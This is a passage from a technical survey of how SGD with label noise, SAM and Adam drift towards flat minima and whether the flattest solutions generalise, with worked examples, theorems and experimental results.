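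Take one eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. At each step, the pull of the loss multiplies the displacement along it by 1 − ηλ, and the noise adds a variance of η²σ²λ. The variance of the displacement settles at the value V for which

V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²σ²λ,

so V = ησ²/(2 − ηλ), or about ησ²/2 when η is small. Steeper directions receive more noise but also pull the weights back harder, and the two effects cancel. The weights jitter by the same amount in every curved direction.

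This is the setting of average sharpness, where noise of variance s² raises the loss by (s²/2) tr(H). With s² = ησ²/2, the jitter raises the average loss by (ησ²/4) tr(H). The gradient of this term points partly along the manifold, where nothing else opposes it. If we measure time τ as η² times the number of steps and let η go to zero, the weights follow the flow

dw/dτ = −(σ²/4) P∇tr(H),

where P keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold. With batches of B examples, the right-hand side is divided by B. In the two-weight network, the flow gives the same shrinkage of η²σ² per step as the exact calculation. (The informal sketch that opens the paper by Li and colleagues has ½ in place of ¼, because it takes the variance of the jitter to be η instead of η/2.)

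The result depends on how the noise variance is spread across directions. If the variance were the same in every direction, V would be proportional to 1/λ, and the drift would lower the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues (a log-determinant) rather than the trace. The weights would also wander at random along the manifold.

### From a local result to a long-run one

In 2019, Blanc and colleagues proved that a zero-error solution attracts label-noise SGD only if it is a local minimum, along the manifold of such solutions, of the mean squared length of ∇f, which is proportional to the trace there. Their analysis covers about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the weights move by about η^0.4. For η = 0.001, the weights move about 0.06 in 63,000 steps, whereas the full drift takes about a million steps. Li and colleagues later described the whole path over η^(−2) steps in the limit of small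 η.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, allow larger learning rates. They show that label-noise SGD approximately follows gradient descent on L + (ησ²/B)R, where

R = −(1/2η) Σ ln(1 − ηλ_k/2) = Σ (λ_k/4 + ηλ_k²/16 + …).

For a small learning rate η, the label-noise penalty R is about a quarter of the trace. As η approaches 2/λ₁, the largest eigenvalue λ₁ dominates R. With η = 0.01, R is 34.7 at minimum A and 25.1 at minimum B. With η = 0.0199, just below the stability limit at A, R rises to 133 at A but stays at 25.1 at B. At practical learning rates, label noise may therefore penalise a few steep directions much more than the trace suggests.

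The theorem guarantees only that, at some time during training, the weights come close to a point where the gradient of the regularised loss, rescaled by the strength of the regulariser, is small. That point could be a poor local minimum or a saddle, so the trace there need not be minimal. The proof assumes that the second derivatives of the network's output change smoothly, which excludes ReLU networks, and that training starts close to a solution with nearly zero loss.

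Damian and colleagues tested the prediction with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, starting from two solutions with 100% training accuracy but only 76% and 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would stay at such solutions because the gradient of every example is zero there, or nearly zero with cross-entropy. They randomly changed 20% of the labels during training. The trace fell from both starting points, and further with larger learning rates, while test accuracy rose.

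Flipping labels also prevents the network from lowering the trace by becoming more confident. In the two-class version of the theory, when one label in five is wrong, the logistic loss is smallest at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a larger margin would raise it.

### What SAM lowers

Wen and colleagues proved that the quantity SAM lowers depends on how many examples it uses at each step. They illustrate this with a loss of four parameters,

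L = F₁x₃² + F₂x₄²,

where F₁ = x₁² + 6x₂² + 8 and F₂ = 4(1 − x₁)² + (1 − x₂)² + 1. Every point with x₃ = x₄ = 0 is a minimum, and the non-zero eigenvalues there are 2F₁ and 2F₂. All three methods in the table quickly reach this surface and then drift along it to different places.

| Method | End point (x₁, x₂) | Non-zero eigenvalues | Trace | Quantity minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch SAM | (0, 0) | 16 and 12 | 28 | Top eigenvalue |
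| Gradient descent on the ascent-direction loss | (1, 1) | 30 and 2 | 32 | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
| 1-SAM | (4/5, 1/7) | 17.5 and 3.8 | 21.3 | Trace |

The ascent-direction loss is L(w + ρg/‖g‖), where g is the gradient at w and ρ is the length of SAM's uphill step. Near a minimum, it exceeds L(w) by about ½ρ² times the curvature along g. Gradient descent on this loss can keep the excess small by approaching the manifold of minima from a side where g points in the direction of smallest non-zero curvature. The excess then depends on the Hessian's smallest non-zero eigenvalue, so gradient descent reduces that eigenvalue and lets the steepest direction become steeper.

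SAM is meant to approximate gradient descent on this loss, but it ignores how the uphill direction changes with w, which reverses the outcome. On a quadratic loss, the extra uphill step makes each update overshoot the minimum, most strongly in the steepest direction. The weights end up bouncing along the top eigenvector, at a distance of ηρλ₁/(2 − ηλ₁) from the minimum. The gradient then points along that eigenvector, so SAM measures the curvature in that direction. This produces a drift of −(ηρ²/2) P∇λ₁ per step.

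1-SAM uses one example at a time, so no such alignment has to develop. If each example has one output f, its own Hessian at an interpolating solution has a single non-zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector ∇f, and the example's gradient nearby must point almost exactly along ∇f. Each step therefore lowers that eigenvalue, which is also the trace of the example's Hessian. Averaged over the examples, the drift is −(ηρ²/2) P∇tr(H).

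Both theorems require a loss that is four times differentiable and very small η and ρ. The full-batch result also needs a gap between the two largest eigenvalues and a ρ that is small compared with η. The 1-SAM result needs each example's loss to reach its minimum at a finite output, which cross-entropy without label noise does not do.

Neither theorem covers batches of intermediate size, the usual choice in practice. Wen and colleagues give an example with two quadratic batch losses whose steepest directions differ. No set of weights can align both batch gradients with their own steepest directions, so the argument fails. We therefore cannot conclude from the theorems whether SAM with 128 examples per step lowers the trace, the top eigenvalue or something in between.

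### What Adam lowers

Most large networks train with Adam or a close relative instead of SGD. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, extended the theory of the slow drift to Adam. With label noise, the squared gradient of weight i near the manifold averages σ²H_ii, so Adam scales that weight's steps by 1/√H_ii. Repeating the balance between noise and pull gives a jitter whose variance is proportional to 1/√H_ii instead of being equal for all weights. The drift then contains

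Σ_i ∇H_ii/√H_ii = 2∇ Σ_i √H_ii.

Adam therefore stops drifting only where the sum of √H_ii, written tr(Diag(H)^(1/2)), is stationary along the manifold.

Unlike measures built from the eigenvalues alone, the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries can differ between two Hessians with the same eigenvalues. If the single curved direction at minimum A lies along one weight, the only nonzero diagonal entry is 100 and the sum is √100 = 10. If the direction is spread evenly over all 100 weights, every diagonal entry is 1 and the sum is 100, the same as at minimum B.

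Such a preference helps when the right solution uses few weights. Li and colleagues tested this on a regression problem with 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, of which only 50 affect the output. The model gives input j the coefficient c_j = u_j² − v_j², with trainable weights u_j and v_j. For solutions in which one weight of each pair is zero, the trace is 4Σ|c_j| and Adam's measure is 2Σ√|c_j|. A solution with two coefficients of ½ therefore has the same trace as one with a single coefficient of 1, but Adam's measure is 41% larger for the first. Adam's test loss fell abruptly towards zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's declined more gradually as examples were added.

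The measure may not fully explain this success. Li and colleagues also tried variants of Adam that divide by the running average raised to a power p instead of ½. These variants lower the sum of H_ii^(1 − p), which is the trace when p = 0. With a small positive p, the sum is close to the trace, yet the test loss still dropped as suddenly as with Adam.

When a product of two or five weight matrices was trained to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, Adam reached a smaller sum of √H_ii than SGD but a larger trace. This is good evidence that Adam does not minimise the trace. Adam also had a higher test error than SGD, although their training errors were similar. Low rank, unlike sparsity, does not mean few non-zero weights, so favouring a small sum of √H_ii gives no particular advantage on this task.

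The theory does not closely match ordinary use of Adam. It leaves out weight decay, so it does not cover AdamW, a common variant. It also assumes that 1 − β₂ shrinks in proportion to η², where β₂ controls how long past squared gradients affect Adam's updates. In the matrix experiments, η was 0.001 and β₂ was 0.999, so 1 − β₂ was a thousand times η².

### Unequal noise across outputs

The label-noise derivation above is for a network with a single output. In February 2026, Xu and colleagues showed that SGD can move towards sharper solutions when a network has several outputs and some have noisier labels than others.

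They start from earlier results that SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises

L(w) + (η/4) × (the mean squared length of the batch gradients).

On the minimiser manifold the full gradient is zero, so the second term measures only how much the gradient varies between batches. It is zero for full-batch gradient descent. It is also zero for SGD without label noise at any solution that fits every example exactly.

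Suppose that the labels of output j have independent noise of variance v_j, and let T_j be the mean squared length of the gradient of output j. With half the squared error and one example per batch, the trace on the manifold is the sum of the T_j, but the fluctuation is the sum of v_jT_j. If all the v_j are equal, the two are proportional and SGD lowers the trace. Otherwise SGD mainly reduces the response of the noisy outputs, even if the response of the quiet outputs grows. The fluctuation always lies between the smallest and the largest v_j times the trace. (The paper prints this inequality with the two quantities interchanged.)

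Xu and colleagues solve the problem exactly for linear networks of any depth, f(x) = W_D…W₁x, trained on labels Vx plus noise. The simplest interesting case has two layers, two inputs with unit variance, two outputs and V equal to the identity matrix. Every minimum then satisfies W₂W₁ = I. The trace is 2‖W₁‖² + 2‖W₂‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

With noise variances (1, 1), fluctuation is lowest when both matrices are the identity. The trace is 8, the smallest possible value for this task. With variances (100, 1), the lowest fluctuation occurs at

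- W₁ = diag(1.19, 0.38),
- W₂ = diag(0.84, 2.67),

or at an equivalent solution obtained by rotating the hidden layer. The trace is about 18.7. Moving there from the identity matrices reduces the fluctuation from 404 to 313, while the trace more than doubles. The large weight of 2.67 leads to the quiet output, whose small errors send little noise back to the first layer. In exchange, the matching first-layer weight can be small, which reduces the noise in the second layer's gradients.

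We can check this without the approximate objective. As with a² − b² in the two-weight network, a step of SGD changes W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ by exactly η²(G₂ᵀG₂ − G₁G₁ᵀ), where G₁ and G₂ are the gradients for the two layers. At an exact solution, this change averages to zero for the weights listed above. At the identity matrices, it averages to zero only if the two noise variances are equal.

Noise variances of (10,000, 1) give a trace of about 146, and the trace grows without limit as the noise becomes more unequal. For any depth D, the trace lies between constant multiples of D√κ and Dκ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance and the constants depend on the task. The top eigenvalue has bounds of the same form when the noise and the inputs line up with the principal directions of V.

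The final trace in this model does not depend on where training starts, so whether training seems to flatten or sharpen the solution depends on the initial weights. In the two-layer example, a standard random initialisation has an expected trace of 8. If the noise is equal and V is multiplied by c, the final trace is 8c. With the same optimiser, training therefore tends to flatten the solution when c = ½ and sharpen it when c = 2.

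### Tests beyond linear networks

Xu and colleagues compared equal and unequal label noise in several small networks. The table lists the standard deviations of the noise.

| Network | Task | Unequal noise | Equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer linear | Learn the identity map with two outputs | 10 and 0.1 | 10 |
| ReLU, 4 hidden units | Imitate a network with 100 hidden units | 3 and 0.03 | 3 |
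| ReLU, 128 hidden units | Classify handwritten digits | 10 for five classes, 1 for the other five | 10 |
| Small transformer | Imitate a larger one | 4 for one output, 0.04 for the rest | 4 |

In all four cases, the trace ended higher with unequal noise. The same happened in a recurrent network, and with both squared error and cross-entropy. The trace rose with the noise ratio and then levelled off, which Xu and colleagues attribute to runs too short for the slowest part of the drift. When they switched the linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the trace stopped rising, as expected if gradient noise causes the increase.

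However, the runs with unequal noise also had less total noise. In the linear model, the final trace depends only on the ratio of the variances, but weaker noise slows the drift. A nonlinear network trained for a fixed time could therefore end at a higher trace just because its total noise was weaker. Lowering one variance while raising another to keep the total constant would separate the two effects.

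Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise may also explain why transformers become sharper as they learn to predict text. Common words such as "the" are easy to predict and nouns and verbs are much harder, so the noise differs greatly between outputs. This is plausible, but they did not test it on language, and their transformer had inputs of dimension 8 and sequences of length 4.

### Where the fluctuation account may fail

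Xu and colleagues minimise an objective that is accurate only to first order in the learning rate, and their result describes the minimum of that objective, not the path that SGD takes. The result does not cover the edge of stability, where the learning rate limits the top eigenvalue. They acknowledge that very large learning rates could suppress the sharpening. Their general argument also assumes that the errors remaining after training are noise independent of the inputs, which is unlikely to hold for a network too small to represent its target.

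One step of the formal proof assumes that the loss grows without limit in every direction. This fails for a linear network, because scaling one layer up and another down by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, however large the weights become. The conclusion probably still holds, since the fluctuation grows along those directions if every output has some noise.

Damian and colleagues constructed an example outside the linear model in which SGD with ordinary batch noise cycles forever. No fixed function of the weights can keep decreasing around a closed loop, so neither the trace nor the gradient fluctuation can be what SGD minimises in every network.

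## Whether the minima with the smallest trace generalise

Label-noise SGD and 1-SAM can lower the trace, but this improves predictions only if the exact fits with the smallest trace also do well on new data. Researchers have proved that they do for several models, mostly ones that must recover a simple rule from few examples. For other models, researchers have constructed exact fits that have the smallest possible trace but fail on almost every new example.

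### Filling in a matrix

A 2 × 2 matrix has top row (1, 1) and bottom row (1, x), where x is unknown. A model predicts the matrix as LRᵀ, the product of two trainable 2 × 2 matrices, and its training loss is the mean squared error on the three known entries. The model can reach zero training loss whatever value it predicts for x, so the data alone do not determine x.

Minimising the trace determines the missing entry x. The prediction for entry (i, j) is the inner product of row i of L and row j of R, so its squared gradient length is the sum of the squared lengths of those two rows. At an exact fit, the trace is twice the mean of these sums over the known entries. If we choose the factors with the smallest trace for each x, the trace is 4.62 at x = 0, 4 at x = 1 and 5.33 at x = 2. It is smallest at x = 1, which is also the only value that gives a matrix of rank one, in which all rows are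 multiples of a single row.

The nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, explains this preference. For a matrix M, it equals the smallest value of ½(‖L‖² + ‖R‖²) over all factors with LRᵀ = M. Minimising it tends to set some singular values exactly to zero, which lowers the rank. The completion with the smallest sum of squared entries instead sets x = 0, which gives a matrix of rank two.

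The trace is a version of the nuclear norm that gives more weight to rows and columns with more known entries. If the known entries are 1, 2 and 2 instead, the rank-one completion has x = 4, but the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1 and the trace at x = 2. Neither criterion recovers the rank-one matrix from so few entries.

Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, proved when the trace does succeed. In their main case, each measurement is a weighted sum of all the entries of an unknown matrix, with independent Gaussian weights. Once the number of measurements exceeds a constant times the rank times the larger dimension, every exact fit with the smallest trace is, with high probability, the true matrix. Minimising the nuclear norm needs a number of the same order. (If L and R have different numbers of rows, they divide each factor's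 part of the trace by its number of rows.)

Their guarantee is weaker when each measurement reveals a single entry, as in the 2 × 2 example. It then limits the error to a fraction γ of the matrix's nuclear norm if the share of known entries is above about

(1/γ) √(r log d_max / d_min),

where r is the rank and d_max and d_min are the larger and smaller dimensions. If we ignore constants, an error of 50% on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 3 requires 29% of the entries. Their simulations suggest that exact recovery needs fewer. They also proved exact recovery for networks with one hidden layer of squaring units and fixed output weights, trained on Gaussian inputs labelled by a smaller network of the same kind.

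### Deeper factorisations

Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the result to products of any number of matrices. They assume the measurements have the restricted isometry property, meaning that the mean squared measurement of any low-rank matrix is within a fraction δ of the sum of its squared entries. Gaussian measurements have this property if there are enough of them.

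With two layers and M = W₂W₁, the trace is then close to 2d₀‖W₂‖² + 2d₂‖W₁‖², where M has d₀ columns and d₂ rows. A sum of two squares is at least twice the product of the numbers squared, so the trace is at least about 4√(d₀d₂)‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. The product ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ is in turn at least the nuclear norm of M. Suitable factors turn both inequalities into equalities. For L layers, the same reasoning gives a smallest trace of about

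2L (d₀d_L)^(1/L) ‖M‖_*^(2 − 2/L),

where ‖M‖_* is the nuclear norm. This expression increases with the nuclear norm at every depth. The exact fit with the smallest trace therefore has a nuclear norm within a factor (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) of the smallest possible.

Because the equivalence is approximate, the theorem guarantees a small test loss but not exact recovery of the true matrix M*. With n Gaussian measurements, the test loss is at most of order (d₀ + d_L)‖M*‖_*² log³n / n. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squared entries does much worse. For a 60 × 60 matrix and 600 measurements, its expected test loss is 83% of the loss from always predicting zero.

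Gatmiry and colleagues used these sizes in their experiments, with a true matrix of rank 3 and networks of 2, 3, 5 and 10 layers. Under label-noise SGD, the trace and the nuclear norm fell together, the nuclear norm approached its smallest possible value, and the test loss dropped sharply. SGD without label noise ended with a much larger test loss. Its training loss occasionally spiked even after falling to about 10⁻¹², and after each spike the trace, the nuclear norm and the test loss were lower. They have no complete explanation for the spikes.

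Without the restricted isometry property, the minimum with the smallest Hessian trace can be a matrix of full rank rather than low rank. Suppose the only measurement is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a symmetric M, the smallest Hessian trace is then proportional to the sum of |σ|^(2 − 2/L) over the eigenvalues σ of M. With more than two layers (L > 2), the exponent is above 1, so spreading a fixed total evenly over all the eigenvalues gives the smallest sum. The flattest solution is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix.

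### Networks with nonlinear units

Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, studied networks whose output is the sum of φ(θ_j · x) over m hidden units, where θ_j contains the input weights of unit j, φ is the activation function, and the output weights are fixed at 1. They proved that if the training inputs are linearly independent, then at the minima with the smallest trace, all units give the same output as each other on each training input. The result holds for φ(z) = z³, and for activations such as z³ + z, whose first and third derivatives are always positive.

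For inputs of length one, the squared gradient length on an example is the sum of φ′(z_j)² over the units, where z_j = θ_j · x. Because the inputs are linearly independent, we can choose the values z_j separately for every example, provided the φ(z_j) add up to the label. Where this sum is smallest, Lagrange's condition requires φ″(z_j) to be the same for every unit, and since φ″ is strictly increasing, the z_j must be equal. For example, if φ(z) = z³ and the label is 2, the squared gradient length is 18 when two units contribute 1 each and about 22.7 when one unit contributes everything.

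Gatmiry and colleagues also proved, under one more condition on φ, that label-noise SGD with a small enough learning rate reaches this solution from any starting point. Their result is stronger than Damian and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees only an approximately stationary point.

But the result concerns simplicity, not test error. Linearly independent inputs require at least as many dimensions as examples, so the data leave some components of the weights undetermined. A network whose units all respond alike may also be wrong if the labels depend on several directions in the input. When there were more examples than dimensions, the units in the paper's experiments formed a few clusters instead of one.

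Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, study test error directly in multi-index models, where the label depends on the input only through a few directions. The inputs are Gaussian, and the network has one hidden layer without bias terms. Its activation can be ReLU, leaky ReLU or an even power such as z².

The first step is to remove the effect of the rescaling symmetry. If a ReLU unit has input weights of length one and output weight a, the rescaling that minimises the trace makes the unit contribute about √d |a|, where d is now the number of inputs. The smallest trace among all rescaled copies of the network is then about √d times the sum of |a| over the units.

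Vardhan and colleagues prove that if a network's units point almost perpendicular to the relevant directions, the smallest trace that rescaling can reach is larger than the best possible by a factor of at least about √n for ReLU units and n^(2/3) for squaring units, where n is the number of examples. Rescaling therefore cannot make these bad networks as flat as possible, although it can make a good network sharp, as Dinh and colleagues showed. A second theorem shows that the test loss of the flattest exact fits shrinks as n grows, provided that a network of the same kind can match the target almost exactly and the labels contain very little noise. With 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, the noise would need a standard deviation below about 0.0006, while the labels vary by about 1.

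Their experiments use these numbers with 100 inputs. They fixed the alignment between the units and the relevant directions, found the output weights with the smallest trace by convex optimisation, and measured the loss on 1,500 new examples. When the target was a sum of five functions, each of one direction, a lower trace went with a lower test loss for all the activations they tried. When the target depended on a single direction, this held for leaky ReLU and squaring units but not for ReLU, where badly aligned networks also had a small trace. The relationship also failed for a target that depended on 50 directions, a case the theory doesn't cover.

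### Why memorising costs no extra trace

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, used a task that a very small network can solve. Each input is a vector of d signs, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained networks with one hidden ReLU layer, using the mean squared error.

If the hidden units have no bias, the minima with the smallest trace generalise well. Once the number of training examples n exceeds a constant times d log d, where d is the input dimension, with high probability every exact fit with the smallest trace has a test error of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The proof multiplies the length of each unit's input weight vector by the size of its output weight, and shows that the smallest trace limits the sum of these products, which restricts how complicated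 the function can be. Wen and colleagues trained such a network with 1-SAM on 100 examples with d = 30, and it generalised perfectly.

With a bias in the hidden layer, a network that memorises the training set can also have the smallest trace. At an exact fit, the trace is twice the mean squared gradient length of the output, so we can examine one training example at a time. Suppose unit j is active on the example, with activation h_j and output weight a_j. The derivative of the output with respect to a_j is h_j. The derivatives with respect to the unit's d input weights and its bias are all ±a_j. The unit therefore contributes

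h_j² + (d + 1)a_j²

to the squared gradient length, which is at least 2√(d + 1) |a_j h_j|. The products a_j h_j over the active units add up to the label, which is ±1, so the total is at least 2√(d + 1). Every exact fit therefore has a trace of at least 4√(d + 1), or 22.3 for d = 30.

To reach this bound, a network needs h_j = √(d + 1) |a_j| for every active unit, and the active units must not cancel one another. The condition places no limit on the number of units or on what they do away from the training examples. Two very different networks satisfy it, with r = (d + 1)^(1/4) in both:

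- The memorising network has one unit per training example x_i, with input weights r x_i, bias −r(d − 1) and output weight y_i/r, where y_i is the label. The unit's activation is r on x_i. Any other vector of signs lowers the weighted sum by at least 2r, which switches the unit off.
- The generalising network has four units, with input weights ±r on the first two inputs and zero on the others, bias −r and output weights ±1/r. Each unit is active for one of the four combinations of the first two signs.

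In both networks exactly one unit is active on each training example, with the same activation and the same output weight, so both have a trace of 22.3. (The paper gives r = (d² + 1)^(1/4) for the second network, but that value does not reach the bound.) The second network is correct on every input, while the first outputs 0 on everything outside the training set and so has an error rate of 1 − n/2^d. With d = 30 and n = 100, the first network is wrong on all but 100 of about a billion inputs.

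The top eigenvalue does not identify the network that generalises either. The memorising network's Hessian has 100 equal nonzero eigenvalues of 0.22, so it resembles minimum B. The generalising network's Hessian has four eigenvalues of about 3 and many smaller ones, so it is closer to minimum A. The Hessian at an exact fit to 100 examples has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so no exact fit with this trace has a smaller top eigenvalue than the memorising network.

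The size of the weights does distinguish the memorising network from the generalising one. At d = 30 and n = 100, the sum of the squared weights is about 485,000 for the memorising network and 68 for the generalising one. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* proves a general version of this comparison and concludes that weight decay, not flatness, selects the generalising solution.

It also tests the idea on small transformers that learn addition modulo 97 or 113, a task on which networks often memorise the training set long before they generalise. Training with SAM alone gave a smaller top eigenvalue, but the networks kept memorising. Weight decay alone led them to generalise, and adding SAM to weight decay made this happen up to four times sooner, counted in passes through the data. (SAM computes two gradients per step, so the saving in computation is about half as large.)

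To explain the speed-up, the paper shows that, for some r, a memorising solution is stable under gradient descent but not under SAM. But a generalising network with the same r has an equal or larger top eigenvalue, so SAM would destabilise it too. The stability argument therefore does not explain why SAM would leave the memorising solution for the generalising one.

### Memorising with continuous inputs

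Wen and colleagues prove that the memorising construction extends beyond inputs made of signs. It works for networks of any depth with a bias in the first layer, if every training input is a corner of the training set's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the inputs. Each training input can then have a unit that responds to it and to no other.

A network with biases can memorise d Gaussian inputs in d dimensions at the smallest possible trace. This holds with probability 1, because d random points in d dimensions are the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. Vardhan and colleagues are therefore wrong that such memorisation depends on discrete data and is unlikely in this setting.

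When there are no more examples than dimensions, the network can memorise the training set even without biases. The inputs are linearly independent, so for each example there is a unit that is active on it and on no other training input. With suitable output weights, the network again reaches the lower bound on the trace. Its predictions on new inputs depend on which combinations of the training inputs they are, and are generally nothing like the target.

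This does not contradict the theorems of Vardhan and colleagues, which, as they acknowledge, hold with high probability for a single network and not for all networks at once. The weights of a trained network depend on the training data, so the theorems do not cover trained networks. The theorem of Wen and colleagues for networks without biases covers every smallest-trace solution, but it requires the number of examples to exceed the number of dimensions by a logarithmic factor.

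### Four similar architectures

Wen and colleagues compared four versions of the network on the sign task. The theorem for batch normalisation assumes a training set in which every pattern of the other inputs appears with all four combinations of the first two signs. The theorem covers solutions whose trace is close to the minimum, because no finite weights reach it exactly.

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does 1-SAM generalise? |
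|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Bias and simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the second row, 1-SAM reached a smaller trace than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test performance declined further after 4,000 epochs. The same happened with softplus units, for which no theorem guarantees that flat memorising solutions exist.

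The two kinds of normalisation affect memorising units differently. The simplified batch normalisation divides each unit's activation by its root mean square over the training set. A unit active on only one of 100 examples then has an activation of 10, while a unit active on a quarter of them has an activation of 2. At the best weights, the trace is about four times this activation, so it is higher for the memorising network (about 40) than for the four-unit one (about 8).

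The solution that 1-SAM found with batch normalisation was easy to interpret. Its four largest units had weights with absolute values between 12.6 and 18.6 on each of the first two inputs, and their weights on the other 28 inputs had a combined length of at most 0.03.

The simplified layer normalisation divides each example's activation vector by its length. If only one unit is active on an example, its normalised activation is 1 however many other examples activate it. The trace is then 2, the smallest possible value, for both the memorising and the four-unit network.

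Even so, 1-SAM found solutions that generalised almost perfectly. This also happened when Wen and colleagues limited the size of the first-layer weights, so that the network could not lower its trace just by increasing them. The trace cannot explain this, since good and bad solutions have equal traces. Wen and colleagues conclude that 1-SAM must favour good solutions through some other mechanism, but do not identify it. The path from the initial weights may lead to a good solution first. Theorems about 1-SAM allow this, because they describe how it moves along the minimiser manifold and do not guarantee that it reaches every flattest point equally often.

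### Classifiers on a line

With one input dimension, memorising is harder because only the two outermost points are corners of the convex hull. A hidden unit that is active on a point in the middle is also active on every point to one side of it. For squared error, earlier work proved that exact fits to noisy labels on a line must be sharp. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* shows that this result does not hold for the logistic loss. The paper measures flatness by the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, not the trace.

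The example uses n equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1 with arbitrary labels. A ReLU network passes through +γ at every positive example and −γ at every negative one, and is almost straight in between. The top eigenvalue is then at most a constant times

(n²γ + 1) e^(−γ),

which tends to zero as γ grows. For n = 100 and γ = 20, this expression is about 0.0004. Growing confidence drives the trace to zero as well, so a network can fit completely random labels and be as flat as we like by either measure.

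But the same work also shows that a small top eigenvalue forces the learned function to be smooth wherever the true probabilities are not close to 0 or 1, provided that the weights do not grow too quickly with n and the network fits the training data at least as well as the true function does. Under these conditions, the excess test loss within such a region falls as n^(−2/5), the best possible rate for functions of this kind. In experiments with up to 400 noisy examples, gradient descent with a constant step size did not end at the overconfident solutions, particularly when n was large.

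### A convex counterexample

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) shows that flat solutions can fail to generalise even when the loss is convex. Its definition of flatness is much stronger than having a small trace. The training loss must be exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the solution, so the trace at the solution is zero.

Their example has 2ⁿ + 1 parameters for n training examples. Each example z is a random string of 2ⁿ bits, and its loss is

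½ max(0, √(Σ z_i w_i² + v²) − ρ)²,

where v is the last parameter. An example therefore penalises w_i only if its bit z_i is 1. For any given i, the chance that z_i is 0 in all n examples is 2⁻ⁿ, but since there are 2ⁿ such parameters, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is about 63%.

Suppose it happens for w₁. The point with w₁ = 1 and all other parameters at zero then has zero training loss, and so does every point within a distance ρ of it. But half of all new examples have z₁ = 1, so the expected test loss is ¼(1 − ρ)², which is about 0.2 for ρ = 0.1. The point with v = ρ and all other parameters at zero has zero test loss, but it lies at the edge of the flat region, and the training loss rises by ½δ² if v increases by δ.

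The training loss is flat at the bad solution because the training data contains no examples that depend on w₁, not because the solution is a simple rule. The same loss has flat minima that generalise, such as the point where every parameter is zero.

Schliserman and colleagues also prove that methods designed to find flat minima can reach solutions that generalise poorly or are sharp. One such method applies gradient descent to the highest training loss within a distance r of the current weights. On a version of the example, if r is slightly larger than ρ, this method converges to a flat minimum whose test loss does not shrink as n grows. SAM can reach a solution with a similarly large test loss when ρ = 0. On another convex loss, it converges to a sharp minimum although a flat one exists. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD are known to generalise at the best possible rate on smooth convex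 losses of this kind.

These are worst cases that depend on carefully chosen losses and settings. The number of parameters grows exponentially with the number of examples, so 100 examples would require about 10³⁰ parameters. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether smaller models can behave the same way, and whether there are convex problems in which every flat minimum generalises badly.

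## The trace and test error in trained networks

A network can memorise its training data with the smallest possible trace, but practitioners may seldom train such a network. Only measurement can show whether the trace goes with test error in the networks they do train. Researchers often run three claims together here:

- The trace predicts test error if, of two trained networks, the one with the smaller trace usually does better on new data.
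- The trace explains test error if a network does better because its trace is smaller.
- Penalising the trace helps if adding it to the training objective lowers test error.

The trace can predict test error without explaining it, as when a higher learning rate lowers both. Cheng and colleagues give the example of weight decay, which penalises the squared length of the weights. Weight decay often improves test accuracy, but rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes that length without changing any prediction, so the length does not reliably explain test accuracy.

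### Thousands of small image classifiers

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures that might predict the generalisation gap, here the difference between the error rates on test and training data. The study trained convolutional networks with three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, and repeats with new random seeds and a second image set brought the total above 10,000.

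They stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01, not after a fixed number of epochs. Stopping every network at the same loss limits the effect of confidence on curvature. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives an exact trace for a convolutional layer and includes a corollary that the trace tends to fall as the training loss falls.

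Jiang and colleagues looked for the largest perturbation of the weights that kept the training error at or below 10%, and scored a network as sharper if that perturbation was smaller. They used either random perturbations, as in average sharpness, or the worst they could find. None of their flatness measures was the trace. They then computed Kendall's τ between each measure and the generalization gap.

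A high τ can be misleading, because a measure that captured only a network's depth and was otherwise random would reach τ = 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in one feature, then averaged over groups and features. The depth measure gets only 0.11 on this controlled score.

| Measure | τ over all networks | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
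| Worst perturbation, scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Worst perturbation, with weight length | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Random perturbation, with weight length | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random perturbation, scaled to each weight | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Length of the weights alone | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| True gap plus random error of 2 percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

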